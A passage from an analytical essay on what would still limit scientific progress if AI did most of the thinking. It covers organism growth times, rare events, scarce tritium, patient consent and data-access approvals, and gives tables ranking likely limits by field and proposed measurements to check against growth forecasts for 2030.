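When each experiment depends on the results of the last, the time organisms take to grow limits how quickly researchers can learn. A question that requires four successive two-year studies in mice takes eight years to answer. Better planning might cut the four studies to two, but even one study would take two years unless a faster measurement could replace it. Studies of long-term outcomes in people have the same problem. A trial to test whether a treatment at age 50 prevents dementia at 75 takes 25 years unless researchers have a reliable surrogate endpoint.

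Researchers can study some rare events by observing many subjects instead of waiting a long time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, they have to treat about 30,000 people. Astronomers who want to see a star explode in our own galaxy can't add subjects, so they have to wait. The last such explosion that people clearly saw with the naked eye appeared in 1604, and better theories won't make the next one happen sooner.

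Some experiments need scarce materials. A fusion plant that burned tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, would use about 55 kilograms a year for each gigawatt of fusion power, which is more than the world's civilian stock. Researchers hope to breed tritium inside the reactor, but they have to build a working reactor to show that this succeeds at full scale.

Consent differs from other bottlenecks because people can have good reasons to refuse. AI could explain a trial more clearly and find patients who might benefit, but it should not pressure them into joining. Communities can also refuse a laboratory or a field trial. Overriding these refusals would raise research output only by removing the protection that consent rules exist to provide.

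### Which limit comes next in each field?

The table ranks the two likeliest limits in each type of field if AI does most of the thinking.

| Field | Most likely next limit | Second candidate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Time to read and understand proofs | Choosing good problems | Strong: mathematicians expect to need months to digest proofs released in a single day |
| Software | Review and testing | Deciding what to build | Fairly strong: reviews took 91 percent longer in teams that used AI heavily |
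| AI research | Experiment compute | Length of training runs | Conflicting: estimates of σ range from about 0 to 2.6 |
| Chemistry and protein design | Capacity of automated laboratories | Interpreting measurements | Moderate: robots can test thousands of mixtures, but software has misidentified new materials |
| Cell and animal biology | Poor models of disease | Growth times | Moderate: calculations and drug failures, but few direct measurements of how well models predict |
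| Medicine | Trials in patients | Choosing the right target | Strong for trials: Moderna chose its vaccine sequence in 2 of 342 days |
| Particle physics and astronomy | Building large instruments | Rare events | Weaker: mostly reasoning from how these fields work |
| Social science with official records | Permission to use data | Long-term outcomes | Weaker: descriptions of typical projects |

The order in mathematics depends on people wanting to understand the new theorems, not just accumulate them. In medicine, better drug targets would mean fewer failed trials, so the second candidate could matter more than the first. But even a company that always chose the right target would still have to test its drug in patients.

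Social scientists often face delays that have nothing to do with thinking or laboratory work. In a project Benjamin Jones describes, economists using American government records have to get approval from the Census Bureau, use a special data centre, and have their results checked before release. AI could write the analysis in minutes, but those steps would take just as long unless the bureau changed its procedures.

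### What each side would expect by 2030

Economic growth will probably not settle the argument by 2030, because a recession or a boom in building data centres could easily hide the differences between the forecasts for a few years. In the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth is still close to 2 percent in 2030 if past trends continue, and above 6 percent if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent.

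Records of research itself would provide an earlier test. Neither side has published the following list, but it follows from their arguments.

| What to measure | If the other limits hold | If thinking loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Experiments take a growing share | Experiments yield more, so their share stays level or falls |
| Laboratory time and technicians' pay | Both become more expensive | Robots and better planning keep costs down |
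| Untested hypotheses | Backlogs keep growing | Reliable rankings let scientists discard most of them |
| Drug trials | More candidates, but similar phase 2 success rates | Clearly higher phase 2 success rates and smaller trials |
| Different fields | Mathematics and software pull far ahead | Biology starts to catch up |

Phase 2 trials may be the most informative of these. Many drugs that enter trials in 2027 will have phase 2 results by 2030, and those results depend on the choice of target as well as the molecule. If AI-designed drugs still succeed in phase 2 at about the usual rate after hundreds of trials, better thinking has probably done little to ease the main limit in medicine. If their success rate doubles, companies will need about half as many phase 2 trials for each success, though they will still have to follow patients in later trials long enough to see whether the drugs work.
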